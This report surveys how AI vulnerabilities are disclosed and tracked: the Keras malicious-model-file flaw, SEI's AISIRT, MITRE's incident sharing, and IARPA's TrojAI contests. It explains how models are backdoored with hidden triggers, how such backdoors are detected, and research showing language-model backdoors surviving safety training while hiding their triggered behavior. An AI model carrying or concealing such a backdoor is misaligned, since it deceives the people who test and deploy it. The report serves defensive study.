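A flaw in Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, shows how vulnerability notes, the CVE list and ATLAS complement one another. Opening a model file from a stranger could run harmful code hidden inside it. The CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note in April 2024, and the flaw appears in the CVE list as CVE-2024-3660. Users could protect themselves by upgrading to version 2.13 or later, which blocks such code by default. The closest technique in ATLAS is publishing a poisoned model, which covers model files that run malicious code.

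### When the fault is in the model

The Keras flaw was fairly easy to repair because it was in the software that opens the model, where programmers could find the lines responsible and change them. A trained model's behavior comes instead from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and usually nobody can identify the ones that cause a particular mistake.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) treats a model's mistakes as vulnerabilities if an attacker can cause them. Its slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The definition doesn't require an error in the code, so an Army model is vulnerable if an attacker can make it ignore a truck, even if all the software around it works as intended.

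This makes it possible to report the flaw, but the later steps are harder. The SEI's 2020 warning applied to a whole class of models, so no single company could fix them all. Even when the flaw is in one company's model, testers would have to check it again after retraining.

After about six months of running AISIRT, McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that existing security processes were mature enough to build on, so the SEI kept its procedure for dealing with people and companies. The main gaps they found were technical. The complexity of AI systems made it harder to judge reports and find causes, and the tools for identifying flaws weren't good enough yet. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

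### Two places to report

In October 2024, MITRE launched its own channel, AI Incident Sharing, with more than 15 companies. The comparison below draws on MITRE's (2024) announcement and Carnegie Mellon's accounts of AISIRT.

| | AISIRT | AI Incident Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, including researchers and developers | Anyone |
| What it collects | Flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use |
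| Who sees it | SEI staff and the affected companies, then the public if the SEI publishes a note | A trusted group, which receives protected and anonymized data |
| What comes out | Repairs, CVE numbers and vulnerability notes | Information that members can use to judge their risks |

An organization that submits an incident to MITRE is considered for membership in the trusted group. This gives companies a reason to report, and anonymity makes reporting less embarrassing. But people outside the group, including users of the affected product, see less. The SEI publishes its notes openly, but it can write one only after somebody finds a flaw that it can describe.

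The two channels overlap when an attacker exploits an unknown flaw. Suppose someone uses such a flaw in a company's AI assistant to steal its files. The company could report the theft to MITRE and the flaw to the SEI. If it told only MITRE, other members might learn of the attack without the assistant's developer hearing about it.

No public document appears to show that the SEI and MITRE exchange these reports. FLARE-AI could help because it can send one report to several places, but Carnegie Mellon did not name MITRE's service among them. The overlap may also be growing. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes plans for MITRE to produce reproducible AI vulnerability reports with the AI working groups for the CVE list and a related list of common software weaknesses. That would bring MITRE closer to the SEI's work on individual flaws.

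### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the SEI and the Applied Physics Laboratory among the four test and evaluation teams in TrojAI, a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The other two teams came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia National Laboratories. Six SEI staff and twelve from the Applied Physics Laboratory helped write the report.

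A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that somebody plants in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The Army's model might recognize every truck except those with a certain yellow mark, and ordinary tests would not reveal this unless a test image contained the mark.

TrojAI started in 2020 and was a series of contests. The test teams prepared sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Four research teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, wrote software to tell them apart. The evaluators ran the software on models they had withheld, so the researchers could not tune it to those models. NIST hosted a public leaderboard that was also open to outside teams.

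IARPA had the researchers work from finished models because organizations often get models from other companies or public collections and can't inspect the training data. The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, malware and, from April 2024, large language models. In the program's second phase, which began in 2022, researchers also looked for ways to remove a backdoor while keeping the model useful.

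Researchers took two approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's numerical weights without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when the researchers had other models for comparison, but on large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

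The results were less encouraging for general scanners. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. Some clean models also had "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. Detecting such a weakness reveals a real problem, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

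No team could be certain that a model was clean after removing a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe earlier research in which backdoors in language models survived further safety training. Training against attacks sometimes made those models better at recognizing their triggers, which hid the bad behavior instead of removing it. This is a serious problem for the SEI's disclosure process, because a company could release a retrained model in good faith without knowing whether the repair had worked.

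Reese and colleagues concluded that traditional detection is obsolete for large language models and would take too much computing. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed word. They recommended that organizations test models before using them in critical systems, check where models and data come from, and watch for odd behavior once the models are in use. The program's results support combining these measures, since detection alone was unreliable.

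### Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's center for NIST

Lincoln Laboratory's main published contribution to AI security is its robustness tests, which look for the same small changes in an image that attackers use to make a model fail. The tests address weaknesses before anyone uses the model, at an earlier stage than the SEI's handling of reported flaws. The laboratory was not among the partners in the 2020 matrix or the TrojAI test teams.

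MITRE's newest role is outside the Defense Department. In December 2025 NIST announced two AI centers that MITRE operates, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks. According to MITRE (2025), the infrastructure center will work on detecting threats in real time, automating responses to them and predicting failures. It will draw on ATLAS and ATT&CK.

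Most of those tasks use AI to defend other systems, while ATLAS and AISIRT are mainly about defending AI itself. The two kinds of work overlap when a power company uses an AI model to spot intruders, because an attacker may try to fool the model first. AISIRT also covers critical infrastructure, so the SEI and MITRE's new center could receive questions about the same incident. In its announcement, MITRE mentions partners in industry and academia but does not name the SEI.
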